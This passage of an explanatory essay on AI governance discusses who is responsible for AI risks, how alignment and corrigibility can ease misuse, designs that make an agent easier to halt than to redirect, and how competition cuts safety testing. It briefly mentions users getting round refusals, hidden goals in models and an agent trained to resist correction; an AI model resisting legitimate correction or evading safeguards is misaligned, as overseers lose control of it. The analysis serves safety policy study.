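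The experts agreed more about who was responsible for acting. For most of the risks, they held government bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI mainly responsible, and thought users and the public were the most exposed. Saeri and colleagues argue that competition discourages developers from taking precautions that mostly benefit other people. Listing the right remedy for every risk does not by itself change that incentive.

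### When one remedy weakens or strengthens another

Lists also tend to omit the ways a remedy for one risk can worsen another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many alignment techniques probably make catastrophic misuse easier. People need an AI to behave predictably if they are to carry out an elaborate plan with it, and alignment makes its behaviour predictable. Training on human feedback makes a model more helpful and honest, which also makes it a better assistant to someone planning an attack. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users often find ways round the refusals.

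The conflict is sharpest for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction and shutdown. Making an agent easier to correct protects people from its mistakes but exposes them more to the mistakes and crimes of whoever is in charge. A hospital manager needs to be able to change the booking agent's goal when it turns out to be wrong, but a corrupt minister could use the same control to have certain patients removed. If the developers train the agent to resist the minister, it may also resist a manager who is right.

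Institutions can reduce this conflict by making a system easier to stop than to redirect. They could let any one of several people halt the agent, since a halted agent cannot carry out a corrupt order, but require two separate offices to approve any change to its goal. If each office had a 5% chance of approving a corrupt change, and the two judged independently, the chance of both approving it would be one in 400. This works less well if the minister appoints the heads of both offices, or if patients would suffer badly while the agent was switched off.

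Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and they examined only some techniques, so others may avoid the trade-off. Research on robustness, which is meant to keep a system's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs, doesn't help someone misuse AI as directly as the techniques they examined.

Reducing competition between developers helps with several risks at once. Suppose a company has six weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but needs six weeks to test whether users can get around its safeguards and another six to look for hidden goals. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the company will probably skip one set of tests. If both companies must wait twelve weeks, each can do all the tests without falling behind the other. The delay lowers the risk of both misuse and misalignment, and makes each company's existing safety work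 more useful.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect the same of outside risk assessments before release, clearer liability for harm and customer identity checks. They conclude that social and legal measures deserve more weight than narrow technical ones because they less often reduce one risk by raising another. They recognise exceptions, such as rules on publishing a model's weights. Publishing the weights lets independent researchers study the model and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but it also gives full access to everyone who wants to misuse the model. A slowdown can also reduce one risk while raising another. If a government slowed the race by licensing only two companies, there would be more time for testing, but those two would have less to fear from other companies.
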